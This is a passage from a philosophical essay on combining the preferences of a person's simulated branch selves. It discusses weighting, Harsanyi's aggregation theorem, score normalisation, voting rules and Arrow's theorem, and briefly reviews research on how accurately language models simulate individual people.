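| Equal per branch, fifty religious runs added | 27% | 23% | 50% | 0.27 | 0.49 | **0.57** | 0.37 |
| Equal per cluster, three clusters | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.33 | **0.60** | 0.43 | 0.40 |
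| Equal per cluster, religion split in two | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | **0.58** | 0.38 |

Another possibility is to give more weight to branch selves whose values are close to Mara's own. They would seem less alien to her, their reasons would be easier to follow, and she would be more likely to act on what they told her. But she ran the simulation because her present values might rest on ignorance or confusion, and this weighting favours the branches where those values changed least. If she has always undervalued friendship, the branch selves who discovered this would get less weight because their values had moved away from hers.

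Being closest to the present Mara probably doesn't make a branch self more truly Mara, either. Every branch began from the same woman at thirty, so the nun's history leads back to her as directly as the mother's does. There is also no single obvious measure of closeness. One branch self might keep nine of Mara's ten main concerns but lose the one she feels most strongly, while another keeps only that one. Mara may still prefer advisers who resemble her, but that is a preference of her present self and doesn't show that they are better advisers.

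None of these weightings is neutral, but Mara can make them harder to abuse. Before anyone sees a result, she should fix the number of runs, the starting state, the length of each life, the filters and the rule for grouping similar branches. Otherwise the operators could keep adding runs until their preferred answer won, even if each run looked reasonable by itself. Exact copies should count once, because they add no new evidence or outlook. Independent runs that end in similar places should each count, because they show how common that kind of ending is.

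Mara should then test whether the answer changes under other weights. If she raises one group's share and keeps the other two in the same proportion to each other, home and family has the highest rescaled average until the religious share passes about 45 per cent or the service share passes about 62 per cent. The religious share in the original sample is 25 per cent, with a standard error of about 4 points, so chance alone is very unlikely to have hidden a true share above 45 per cent. But a biased choice of runs or an error in the simulator could easily hide one.

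### How accurately current systems simulate real people

Nobody can yet run a person's life forward from a complete copy of her present state. The closest existing work uses large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to predict how particular people would answer questions. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which an AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The researchers gave a model each transcript and told it to imitate that person. They compared its responses with the person's own on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and on personality tests and economic games.

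The headline figure from the first version of this work was 85 per cent. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the simulations were 85 per cent as accurate at reproducing participants' answers as the participants themselves were two weeks later, not that they matched 85 per cent of the answers.

The current version of the study, which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also gives the raw figures. People repeated their own survey answers 79.5 per cent of the time. Simulations built from interviews matched 69.4 per cent of the answers, and adding other survey responses raised this to 72.8 per cent. Simulations given only demographic facts, such as age, sex and politics, matched 60.4 per cent, barely better than the 59.3 per cent achieved by giving everyone the most common answer. Dividing by 79.5 to normalise the scores gives even that guess about 75 per cent, so a normalised score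 of 85 is less impressive than it sounds.

Rich information about a person clearly improved predictions of these attitudes, and it also improved predictions of personality traits. It did not help with the economic games, in which people made choices for real money. The average error in the games was 0.29 with the combined information and 0.27 with demographics alone, compared with 0.21 for people repeating their own choices. The simulations were also more calculating and self-interested than the participants, and the extra information did not correct this.

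Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) report a less favourable result in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. Each "digital twin" was a language model supplied with one person's answers to more than 500 questions. They ran 19 new studies, with 164 measured outcomes, on both the people and their twins. To score accuracy, they divided the average gap between person and twin by the width of the scale and subtracted the result from one. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 0.83.

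| Information given to the model | Average accuracy | Average correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full set of answers made almost no difference to accuracy. It did improve the correlation, which measures how well the twins' answers predict who will answer higher or lower than others, but the correlation was still weak at 0.197. Peng and colleagues also found that the twins' answers varied less than real people's and tended towards stereotypes.

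The gap between the two studies probably has several causes. The General Social Survey asks about politics, religion and family, which a life-story interview also covers, although Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped substantively with the interview. Many of the twin studies asked people to respond to unfamiliar situations, such as deciding whether to apply for a particular job. The studies also used different models, and the newer model may explain some of the improvement. For Mara, the unfamiliar situations matter more, because the simulation has to predict what she would do in places she has never been. If it also relied on stereotypes, her hundred branches might describe the likely futures of a typical thirty-year-old of her background, with too few unusual lives.

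None of these studies tested a prediction about what someone would value decades later. *Identity from the Outside* describes the evidence from the interview study as "not longitudinal", and the retest came after two weeks. Forty years is about a thousand times as long. A better test could use old surveys that followed the same people for decades. Researchers would build a simulation of someone from her answers at thirty and compare its predictions with her answers at sixty, making sure the model hadn't been trained on the later answers.

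Even this would show only one of the lives each person might have led. Researchers would need many people to check the proportions. If the simulation gave each of a thousand people a 25 per cent chance of ending up religious, about 250 of them should have done so. A result close to that would support the overall frequencies, but not show that 25 per cent was the right figure for any one person.

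## Averaging the branches' scores

The simplest way for Mara to combine the hundred reports is to take a weighted average. She multiplies each branch's score for an option by that branch's weight, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. The combined score of an option *x* is

S(*x*) = *w*₁ × *u*₁(*x*) + *w*₂ × *u*₂(*x*) + … + *w*₁₀₀ × *u*₁₀₀(*x*),

where *u*₁(*x*) is the score that branch 1 gives to *x*, *w*₁ is the weight of branch 1, and the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, home and family gets 0.40 × 6 + 0.35 × 10 + 0.25 × 20 = 10.9. Relief work gets 4.0, her present life gets 10.85 and the contemplative order gets 26.05. The order wins easily, although seventy-five of the hundred branch selves prefer home and family to it.

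An average takes account of how strongly each branch self prefers one option to another, which a ranking leaves out. Suppose one branch self scores two options 5 and 4, another scores them 6 and 4, and a third scores them 1 and 10. Two of the three slightly prefer the first option, but the second has the higher average, 6 to 4. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, uses similar numbers to argue that anyone who knows the scores should combine the scores rather than the rankings.

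### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding scores. His theorem is about a society of different people and has three premises, which *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) sets out with minimal mathematics. The first is that each person's preferences among gambles fit a utility function. The second is that the combined ranking of gambles, from better to worse overall, fits one too. The third, *ex ante Pareto*, is that a gamble at least as good as another for everyone is at least as good overall, and is better overall if it is also better for someone. Given all three, the combined ranking must follow a weighted sum of the individual utilities.

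Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove this with fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so each has a scale that runs from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana. Ann scores an apple at *a* and Bob scores a strawberry at *s*. On the overall scale, two coconuts are worth 0 and two bananas are worth 1. Let *x* be the overall value of an apple for Ann together with a strawberry for Bob, and compare two coin tosses:

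- Heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts.
- Heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

In both tosses, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut, so by Pareto the tosses are equally good. The top toss is worth *x*/2. The other is worth half the value of Ann's apple alone plus half the value of Bob's strawberry alone, so *x* is the sum of those two values. By Pareto, the overall value also follows Ann's scale whenever Bob's fruit stays the same. Her apple therefore adds *w* × *a*, where *w* is the overall value of a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob. Bob's strawberry similarly adds *v* × *s*, so *x* = *w* × *a* + *v* × *s*.

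If Mara accepts the same premises for her branch selves, the theorem implies that her present life cannot rank first, whatever positive weights she chooses. Every branch self would prefer a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of home and family and a 25 per cent chance of the order. The service group scores this gamble at 4.5 and her present life at 4, the home group scores them at 8.25 and 5, and the religious group at 40 and 30. By Pareto, the gamble is better overall. But a gamble can't be better than both of its possible outcomes, so either home and family or the order must be better than her present life. The theorem doesn't determine which, and relief work would rank first if she gave the service group enough weight.

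### Doubts about the premises

Some branch selves may be unable to give exact scores. A woman in the home group might say only that the order deserves between 1 and 6. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, represent such a person by a set of utility functions and obtain a set of weighted sums rather than one. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, also obtain weighted sums, using a version of Pareto that still applies when some people reserve judgement. Mara can calculate the average at both ends of the range. If the whole home group were this unsure, the order's raw average would lie between 25.35 and 27.1, and the order would win at either end.

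The premise about the combined ranking can conflict with fairness. If two branch selves have equally strong claims and want opposite things, tossing a coin seems fairer than choosing one of them. But if the two options are equally good overall, expected utility theory implies that the coin toss is only as good as either option. Peter Diamond raised this kind of objection against Harsanyi in 1967. The objection should trouble Mara only on the claims reading.

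Pareto is harder to accept when people hold different beliefs. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Maura and Noni are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*, which could be a presidential biography or a modern political drama. Maura would score the biography at 3 and the drama at −5, while Noni would score them the other way round. Each is 75 per cent confident that the film is the kind they like, so each expects a score of 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1 from going, compared with 0 from staying in. They agree to go, but their average score will be −1 whichever film is showing.

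Mara's branches could agree in the same way. One branch self might favour relief work because she expects a ten-year posting, and another because she expects the agency to send Mara home after one year. To avoid this, Pettigrew averages only the utilities of outcomes and uses the present self's beliefs about how likely each outcome is. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler keep the group's beliefs in the calculation, but restrict Pareto so that it yields one weighted sum for utilities and a separate one for beliefs. In either case, Mara needs each branch self to score particular outcomes, such as ten years abroad, and not just "relief work".

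The theorem still holds approximately if the combined ranking violates Pareto by a limited amount. Nascimento (2025) proves in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* that the resulting scores then differ from a weighted sum by at most half that amount.

A more serious gap is that Harsanyi's theorem shows only that some weights exist for each set of utility functions. Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi had therefore not really derived utilitarianism, because a utilitarian fixes the weights in advance and keeps them the same whatever people's utilities turn out to be. Mongin (2010) explains that equal weights require a further assumption of symmetry. The units also matter, because multiplying all of one person's scores by ten has the same effect as multiplying her weight by ten. So Mara can accept all of Harsanyi's premises and still not know whether to enter the order or go home.

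### Pettigrew's group of selves

Pettigrew arrives at the weighted average by thinking about a single life. In his example, Aneri is choosing between training for the police and working as a conservation officer. Police work would frustrate her as she is now, because it allows so little self-direction. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs, and the more conformist woman she would probably become in the police would be content there. Pettigrew treats Aneri as a group of past, present and future selves, with the present self deciding for them all. In *Dementia, decision-making, and changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) compares this to heading a university department, a job that rotates among colleagues. The current head may favour her own projects to some extent but must also consider everyone else's.

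He argues for averaging from what he calls the principle of minimal mutilation, on which a group's combined attitudes should be no further from its members' attitudes than necessary. Suppose Omar, Pepijn and Quentin score the cinema at 3, 8 and 6, and darts at 6, 9 and 3. Combined scores of 6 for the cinema and 1 for darts would be a poor proposal, because 6 and 4 would be closer to all three men's scores. If we plot each man's two scores as a point on a graph, the weighted averages of the three points fill the triangle between them. Any proposal outside the triangle could be moved closer to all three points at once. Once a proposal is inside the triangle, moving it closer to one point takes it further from another.

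The proof uses straight-line distance, which Pettigrew derives from five conditions he thinks any measure of disagreement should meet. He admits that rival methods have attractive features and that no method can have them all. His argument is also too permissive to give much guidance. The corners of the triangle count as weighted averages, so giving all the weight to Quentin would pass the test.

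Pettigrew therefore needs separate reasons for the weights. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), an Open for Debate blog post named after the book, he says that a person owes her future selves some weight because the decision affects them, and owes her past selves some if their sacrifices put her where she is. She may give her present values a bit more weight. These duties leave the exact weights open, so it can be rational to adopt a child without currently wanting to.

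The distance argument also applies to Mara's branches, because it holds for any set of scores, regardless of when or whether the people who give them live. The reasons for the weights mostly don't carry over. Mara's decision won't affect a nun in a life that never happens, and the nun has sacrificed nothing for Mara, so any claim the nun has must still come from holding an outlook that Mara could come to share.

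Pettigrew's formula also differs from the average over all hundred branches. It averages the utilities of only the selves who would exist in each possible future, then weights the futures by their probability given the choice. Under this rule, mostly religious selves would score the order and mostly home-loving selves would score the family. Suppose that whichever new life Mara chose, 80 per cent of her future selves would come to share its values and the rest would split evenly between the other two groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, and counting only those future selves, relief work would get 0.80, home and family 0.88 and the order 0.83. Each life's score rises because choosing it would lead more of her future selves to share its values. Mara avoided this problem earlier by using probabilities from before any advice. Any weight she gives her present values would also reduce the effect.

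### Putting the scores on one scale

In the raw average, the religious group makes up a quarter of the branches but supplies 25 of the order's winning 26.05 points, or 96 per cent, so Mara should check the units before she believes the result. Even with only 8 religious branches, alongside 49 service branches and 43 home branches, the order would still beat home and family by 9.3 to 8.8.

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord describe an extreme version of this problem for someone unsure which moral theory is true. She is 99.9999 per cent confident in utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.0001 per cent to a view that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If the two theories agree about the value of a life, the tiny chance that the strict view is right will stop her from lying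 even to save billions of people.

They discuss several ways to rescale the scores so that equally weighted views have what they call "equal say". *Range normalisation* gives every branch the same gap between the scores of its best and worst options. Mara subtracts a branch's lowest score from each of its scores, then divides the results by the gap between its highest and lowest scores. This gives the 0-to-1 scale used earlier to compare weightings. The religious group's 0, 20, 100 and 30 become 0, 0.2, 1 and 0.3.

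*Variance normalisation* gives every branch's scores the same spread. Mara subtracts the branch's mean from each score and divides the result by the branch's standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from the mean. The standard deviation is about 3.61 for the service group, 3.64 for the home group and 37.67 for the religious group, so this method also shrinks the religious scores to roughly a tenth of their size relative to the others.

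| Method | A: relief work | B: home and family | C: order | D: present life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 4.0 | 10.9 | **26.05** | 10.85 |
| Equal range | 0.40 | **0.64** | 0.355 | 0.41 |
| Equal variance | −0.13 | **0.52** | −0.28 | −0.11 |

Home and family wins under both methods. It also wins if Mara equalises the gap between each branch's best score and its mean, or between its mean and its worst score. The result is therefore fairly robust among methods that give the branches similar influence, but it depends on whether they should have similar influence. If the religious branch selves actually care ten times as much, the raw scores are right and rescaling hides a difference that matters. Even a smaller difference would be enough. Since the other groups' scores run from 0 to 10, the order wins whenever the religious group's best and worst options are at least 2.4 times as far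 apart as theirs in real strength of feeling.

On the evidence reading, the religious group's wider scale most likely reflects a difference in units, like that between Fahrenheit and Celsius. On the claims reading, the group may really feel more strongly. Mara could still rescale for fairness, so that one passionate minority doesn't decide everything, but she would be overriding the strength of their feeling rather than measuring it.

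Equalising range and equalising variance can give different answers when branches distribute their scores differently. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine Sophie, who is 99 per cent confident in a utilitarianism with upper and lower limits on value and 1 per cent confident in a view on which lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. Range normalisation treats the lie as being as bad on the absolute view as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. Sophie must therefore tell the truth, even if her confidence in the absolute view were a million times smaller. The method favours any view that sorts options into two extreme sets, because nearly every choice between the sets has the highest possible stakes. Variance normalisation reduces this advantage. None of Mara's groups has scores this lopsided, and the gap between best and worst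 is about 2.7 standard deviations for each group, so the two methods give her nearly the same answer.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour variance normalisation, partly because of a geometrical argument. A branch that gave every option the same score would have no influence on the choice, so they measure a branch's influence by how far its scores are from the nearest set of equal scores. With straight-line distance, this is equivalent to using the standard deviation of the branch's scores. They acknowledge that other measures of distance support other methods, including equal range. They also show that when all branches have equal variance, slightly increasing any branch's weight improves the expected choice by the same amount, as judged by that branch.

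### An extra option that nobody chooses

Rescaling creates a new problem, because the scale depends on which options are on the list. Suppose someone adds a fifth option for Mara, emigrating and cutting off all contact with her family. The home group scores it at −30, and the service and religious groups both score it at 0. Every branch self ranks it last or tied for last, and it comes last under both methods, but adding it changes which of the original four options wins.

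| Method, with the fifth option on the list | A: relief work | B: home and family | C: order | D: present life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal range | **0.66** | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Equal variance | **0.49** | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

The home group's scale now runs from −30 to 10, so the gap between relief work and home life takes up only the top quarter of it. Relief work's rescaled score in this group rises from 0 to 0.75, although none of these women likes relief work any better than before. The score rises only because the scale now includes an option they would like much less.

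Pettigrew objects to equal ranges on the same ground. His character Michael imagines worse and worse tortures, and each new one becomes the bottom of his scale, so his score for a lemon ice cream rises even though he enjoys it no more than before. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post about these methods, states a general limit: no rescaling of this kind can respect Pareto, avoid making one view a dictator and also ignore irrelevant options. The same limit applies to lying, so a branch self who knew the method could gain by exaggerating how much she disliked an option.

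A better approach is to set the scale by equalising the views' expected range or variance across all the choices a person might face. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this *broad* normalisation, and call methods that use only the current options *narrow*. They prove that any narrow method can recommend A over B, B over C and C over A when the options are compared in pairs. Broad normalisation also lets a decision matter more to some branches than to others. If the service group cares a lot about world poverty but little about where Mara lives, its scores for the options in most of her housing decisions should be close together, but a narrow method would stretch them apart.

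Broad scaling is difficult in practice because nobody can list every choice a person could face. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that they are describing the correct choice, not a procedure for finding it. Mara can get part of the benefit by writing a long and varied list of situations before the simulation starts and having every branch score them all. Adding a fifth option to her decision later would then leave the scale unchanged.

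### Comparing strength of feeling within one person

Rescaling would be less important if Mara could find out directly whether the religious branch selves care more. Harsanyi thought that people could make such comparisons through empathy. In his method, Mara would ask whether she would rather be the nun in a convent or the mother with her children, and how large a risk she would take to be one rather than the other. Her answers would place both women on one scale. But she would have to see each life as the woman living it does. L. A. Paul, whose work on transformative experience Pettigrew discusses, argues that people often can't do this for the selves they might become.

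Another way to compare the branches' scores is to find something that matters equally in every branch. If Aneri joins the police, her values will change, but she may still prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla as strongly as she does now. Pettigrew points out that this fixes the unit of her scale but not its zero. He needs both because in his theory different selves score different futures, and raising one self's scores by a constant would favour the futures in which that self exists.

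Mara's problem is easier in this respect because the same hundred branches score all her options, so adding 50 to every score from one branch would raise all the options equally. She needs only a common unit. Suppose all the branch selves remember a week of severe toothache from childhood, and each says how many points it would be worth to avoid another. The service and home groups say 1 point. If the religious group says 4, one of its points is worth a quarter of a point on the other scales, and the order narrowly wins, but if it says 5, home and family wins.

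The comparison still assumes that a toothache matters equally to everyone. A nun who had spent decades learning not to mind pain might give it only 2 points, which would make her other preferences look stronger than they are. Mara should try several anchors, preferably unrelated ones, and see whether they give similar units.

Pettigrew's own solution relies on memory. A later self compares how much her liking for something has changed with how much she used to prefer one thing to another. Aneri might judge that her liking for police work has grown by as much as she once preferred chocolate to vanilla. Mara's branch selves all remember being the same woman of thirty, so they can measure their changes against that woman's preferences. Two strangers have no such shared starting point, so comparison is more promising within one person than between people, although a seventy-year-old may not remember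 accurately how strongly she felt forty years earlier.

### Averaging scores and averaging aims

Averaging the scores that the branch selves give each option is different from averaging the options they want. Suppose half of them want no prayer and half want to pray ten hours a day. The average is five hours, which both halves may like least because it is too much for someone with a job and children and too little for the religious life the other half wants. Each half might score its own aim at 10, the other half's aim at 2 and five hours at 1. The average scores are then 6 for no prayer, 1 for five hours and 6 for ten, so a rule that picks the option with the highest average score would not choose five.

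The two calculations sometimes agree. If each branch self's dissatisfaction grew with the square of the distance from her aim, a self who wanted no prayer would lose 25 points at five hours and 100 at ten. Five hours would then have the best average score, because both halves would accept a moderate loss to avoid a very large one. So whether the midpoint is a good compromise depends on how the selves feel about it, which we can't tell from their aims alone.

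Averaging can sensibly favor an option that nobody ranks first. Pettigrew discusses a case in which ten miners are trapped together in one of two flooding shafts. Blocking one shaft saves all ten if they are in it and kills all ten if they are in the other. Blocking neither saves nine. Kai is certain that the miners are in shaft A and Leo is certain that they are in shaft B, so each prefers blocking that shaft to blocking neither. With equal weights, blocking either shaft saves an average of five miners, while blocking neither saves an average of nine, because both men expect it to save nine.

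Mara would repeat the mistake about prayer on a larger scale if she divided her life in proportion to the branches, spending 40 per cent of her time in relief work, 35 per cent at home and 25 per cent in the convent. She would be away for most of her children's lives, and the order might not accept a nun who was there for only three months a year. None of the hundred branch selves has scored this life. If Mara finds it attractive, she should add it to the list of options and ask them to score it.

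## Majority and ranked voting among the branches

To average the branches' scores, Mara has to know whether a point from a nun is worth as much as a point from a relief worker. She can avoid that question by asking each branch self only for a ranking, which needs no common scale. *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, an interview with the philosopher, recommends voting for a similar reason when people are unsure which moral theory is true and the theories only rank the options, without showing how far apart they are.

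| Group | Branches | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service | 40 | A: relief work | B: home and family | D: present life | C: order |
| Home | 35 | B: home and family | D: present life | C: order | A: relief work |
| Religion | 25 | C: order | D: present life | B: home and family | A: relief work |

### One vote for each ideal self

Alex Horne considers a vote of this kind in *Too many cooks* (2022), though he ultimately prefers to leave the final choice to the actual person. He starts from the view that a person's reasons depend on her desires. People who hold this view often expect definite answers about what she should do, because she can weigh her desires by their strength. Horne argues that idealisation undermines this expectation. Full information removes desires that rest on mistakes, but it also adds new desires. Someone who has never heard of kiwi fruit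 has a reason to try one if she would love it, and the same is true of Morris dancing and careers.

Horne's main example is Greenie, who wants health, happiness and close relationships and has a very strong desire to protect the environment. She could be a conservationist, a marine biologist, a climate scientist or an investment banker in green technology. She might also find purpose and good company as an eco-terrorist. If one ideal self could find all these lives equally attractive, it could not choose among them. If no single self could, Greenie has several ideal selves, and the terrorist and the conservationist will be appalled by each other. Horne doubts that a standard such as coherence or elegance can decide between them, because if it is part of what makes a self ideal, every ideal self already meets it.

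Under what Horne calls the *democratic solution*, Greenie should do whatever her ideal selves would choose by voting. *Aggregating moral preferences* (Adler 2016) addresses a similar problem in ethics. Some philosophers define moral facts by the preferences of idealised advisers, so they need a way to combine those preferences if the advisers disagree.

Votes are harder to count in Greenie's case than in Mara's, where the simulation at least shows how often each outlook occurs. Horne holds that a person has as many ideal selves as there are consistent sets of desires and values to start from, so the terrorist outlook might have one vote or a thousand, depending on how finely one divides Greenie's desires.

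### Three ways to count the same rankings

Under *plurality rule*, each branch self votes for her favourite option and the option with the most votes wins. Relief work wins with 40 votes, against 35 for home and family, 25 for the order and none for Mara's present life. Yet sixty of the hundred branch selves rank relief work last, so it would lose 60–40 against any of the other three options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* calls such an option a *Condorcet loser* and treats the possibility of electing one as the most pervasive problem with plurality rule.

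*Pairwise majority* compares the options two at a time. Home and family beats relief work 60–40 and each of the other two options 75–25, so it is the *Condorcet winner*, the option that defeats every rival. Its 20-branch lead over relief work is about two standard errors, so this result is less likely to be an accident of sampling than the service group's narrow lead in first places.

The *Borda count* uses every place in the ranking. With four options, a first place earns 3 points, a second place 2, a third place 1 and a last place 0. Home and family gets 40 × 2 + 35 × 3 + 25 × 1 = 210 points.

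| Rule | A: relief work | B: home and family | C: order | D: present life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (first places) | **40** | 35 | 25 | 0 |
| Pairwise majority (contests won) | 0 | **3** | 1 | 2 |
| Borda count (points) | 120 | **210** | 110 | 160 |

An option's Borda score is the total number of votes it receives across all its pairwise contests, which for home and family is 60 + 75 + 75 = 210. The Borda count therefore depends on the size of each win or loss, while pairwise majority depends only on which option won.

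The two methods can disagree. In an example of Condorcet's with 81 voters, candidate A beats B by 41 to 40 and beats C easily, but B has more Borda points than A, 109 to 101. Donald Saari argues that B is the better choice. He sets aside 33 voters whose rankings form cycles, with equal numbers ranking the candidates ABC, BCA and CAB, or the reverse of these, because he thinks their views cancel out. Among the other 48 voters, B leads A by 28 to 20. Defenders of A reply that a candidate who would beat any challenger best represents the group.

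A Borda count also gives voters a motive to lie. Suppose the service group tries to keep home and family from winning by ranking it last, behind Mara's present life and the order. Home and family falls to 130 points, but Mara's present life rises to 200 and wins, which the service group likes less than home and family. Mara can discourage such tactics by not telling the branch selves how she will combine their rankings.

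### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

Pairwise majority may produce no winner. Suppose each group has 33 branches, and the religious branch selves see relief work as a vocation like their own. They now rank the order first, relief work second, home and family third and Mara's present life last. The other two groups keep their rankings. Relief work then beats home and family 66–33, home and family beats the order 66–33, and the order beats relief work 66–33. Whichever of these lives Mara chose, two thirds of her branch selves would prefer another. With these rankings, the original group sizes of 40, 35 and 25 also produce a cycle, and the same three contests end 65–35, 75–25 and 60–40.

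If Mara held the votes in rounds, the result would depend on their sequence. Suppose she puts relief work against home and family, then the winner against the order, then that winner against her present life. Relief work wins the first round, the order wins the second and her present life wins the third. She would keep her present life, although all 99 branch selves prefer home and family. *Voting Methods* uses the same pattern of rankings to show how a moderator could manipulate an election. Requiring more than two thirds of the votes would break the cycle but leave the comparisons in all three rounds undecided.

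The Borda count does pick a winner here. Home and family gets 198 points, relief work 165, the order 132 and Mara's present life 99. But home and family wins only because the list includes Mara's present life, which every branch self ranks below it. If Mara takes her present life off the list, the other three options tie on 99 points each.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that problems of this kind affect every rule based on rankings alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions, which in Mara's case are:

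- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for any combination of rankings the branches might report.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if every branch self prefers one option to another, the result does too.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single branch gets its way on every strict preference regardless of what the others report.
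- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the result for any two options depends only on how the branches rank those two against each other.

With three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions. Pairwise majority violates social ordering, and both the Borda count and plurality violate independence. Under plurality, home and family would beat relief work 60–40 if they were the only options, but adding the order as a third option takes 25 votes from home and family, so relief work wins. When used to rank all the options, plurality also violates weak Pareto, because it ties two options that no branch ranks first, even if every branch prefers one to the other. Always copying branch 37's ranking would meet every condition except non-dictatorship.

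Mara should keep the first condition, because she should choose her rule before she sees the branches' reports, when they could still contain any rankings. Susan Hurley argued that Arrow's theorem does not apply to someone weighing moral values, because a moral value can rank a given set of options in only one way, so nobody needs a rule for every possible combination of rankings. Her argument does not apply to branches, which are more like people than like moral values in this respect.

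Horne is fairly confident that social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences, could supply a procedure that avoids the technical problems. But the theory can't always supply a single winner without some way of breaking ties. Suppose there are only three options and the three equal groups form the cycle described above. Replacing each life with the next one in the cycle turns each group's ranking into another's, so any rule that picked relief work would favour either that life or one of the groups. A rule that treats all branches alike and all lives alike has to declare a tie. When several rules each pick a winner, they may pick different ones, as plurality and Borda do for Mara. Having to choose among the rules then brings back part of the underdetermination that Horne describes.

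### Voting on separate questions

Mara could ask the branch selves about the considerations behind her choice instead of the choice itself. Suppose three of them agree that she should enter the order if and only if she is suited to living under obedience and a life of prayer is worth giving up a family for.

| | Is prayer worth giving up a family for? | Is Mara suited to obedience? | Should she enter the order? |
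|---|---|---|---|
| Branch 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Branch 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Branch 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority answers are inconsistent even though each branch self is consistent. Two of the three think prayer is worth the sacrifice, two think Mara is suited to obedience, and two think she should stay out. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists coherent group judgements and preferences among the field's central problems.

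Because of this dilemma, Mara's decision depends on what the branches report. She will enter the order if they report their values and their views of her character and she works out what the majority views imply, but not if they report verdicts. On the claims reading, voting on the verdict seems fairer, because two of the three branch selves object to the life she would lead. On the evidence reading, she may learn more from the separate questions, especially if some branch selves are better judges of her temperament than of the value of prayer.

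Majority votes on separate questions can also produce a consistent combination of answers that no voter chose. *Voting Methods* describes 13 voters who each answer yes or no to three proposals. "No" wins each vote 7 to 6, although no voter said no to all three. If the questions were whether Mara should live abroad, have children and join a religious community, she could end up with a life that none of her branch selves recommended. Having them vote on whole lives avoids this, but they can choose only among the lives she thought to list.

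### Would a vote favour moderate selves?

Horne suspects that a vote would tend to reject extreme options. Greenie's terrorist and cult-leader selves would have few allies, while the more conventional options would get wider support. He says a theorem Duncan Black proved in 1948 would support this if her options lay on a single line, but he calls that a big "if".

Black's *median voter theorem* assumes that preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that each voter has a favourite point on the line and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. With an odd number of such voters, majority votes between pairs of options never cycle, and the median voter's favourite wins. In the example from *Arrow’s Theorem*, Papa Bear wants his porridge as hot as possible, Mama Bear wants it as cold as possible, and Baby Bear prefers it warm, then hot, then cold. Warm porridge beats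 each alternative by two votes to one.

Mara's original rankings fit this pattern. All three groups have single-peaked preferences when her options lie on a line in the order relief work, home and family, present life, contemplative order, perhaps running from the most involvement with other people to the least. An even number of branch selves, such as the hundred here, can cause problems, but the 50th and 51st along the line both favour home and family, so the result is the same.

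This gives Horne's suggestion only limited support. Plurality picked relief work, which lies at one end of the line. Even pairwise majority picks the median of whichever group is voting, which need not be moderate by anyone else's standards. With 51 service branches, the median would be relief work, and if most of Greenie's ideal selves were terrorists, their choice would win.

Life choices may not lie on one line in any case. Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that no ordering of the options makes the preferences in a cycle single-peaked. Whichever of three lives goes in the middle, nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks it last of the three, but in Mara's cycle each life comes last for one group. Only a small change produced that cycle: the religious group began to prefer relief work to family life. They were comparing lives by whether each was a vocation, while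 the line ordered them by how much company they offered. Lives also differ in danger, income and the chance of having children, and each group may care most about a different one. Horne likewise asks why extremity should be the scale for Greenie's careers.

*Arrow's Theorem* mentions evidence that discussion sometimes brings a group's preferences closer to a single line. Mara's branch selves have never met, so discussion has not had this effect on their rankings.

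### Strength of preference

The main objection to rankings is that they leave out how much each branch self cares. *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), a book on how to act when unsure which moral theory is true, raises this objection against choosing the option most likely to be right. Suppose someone is 51 per cent confident in a theory on which act A is permissible and act B is slightly wrong, and 49 per cent confident in a theory on which A is gravely wrong and B is permissible. If she follows the more probable theory, she accepts a 49 per cent chance of doing something gravely wrong to avoid a 51 per cent chance of doing something slightly wrong.

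Pairwise majority voting can also choose an option that the majority only slightly prefers and the minority strongly opposes. Suppose 51 of Mara's 100 branch selves score relief work at 10, home and family at 9 and the order at 0, while the other 49 score home and family at 10, the order at 5 and relief work at 0. Relief work beats each alternative 51–49, although choosing home and family instead would lower each majority self's score by only one point and raise each minority self's score by ten.

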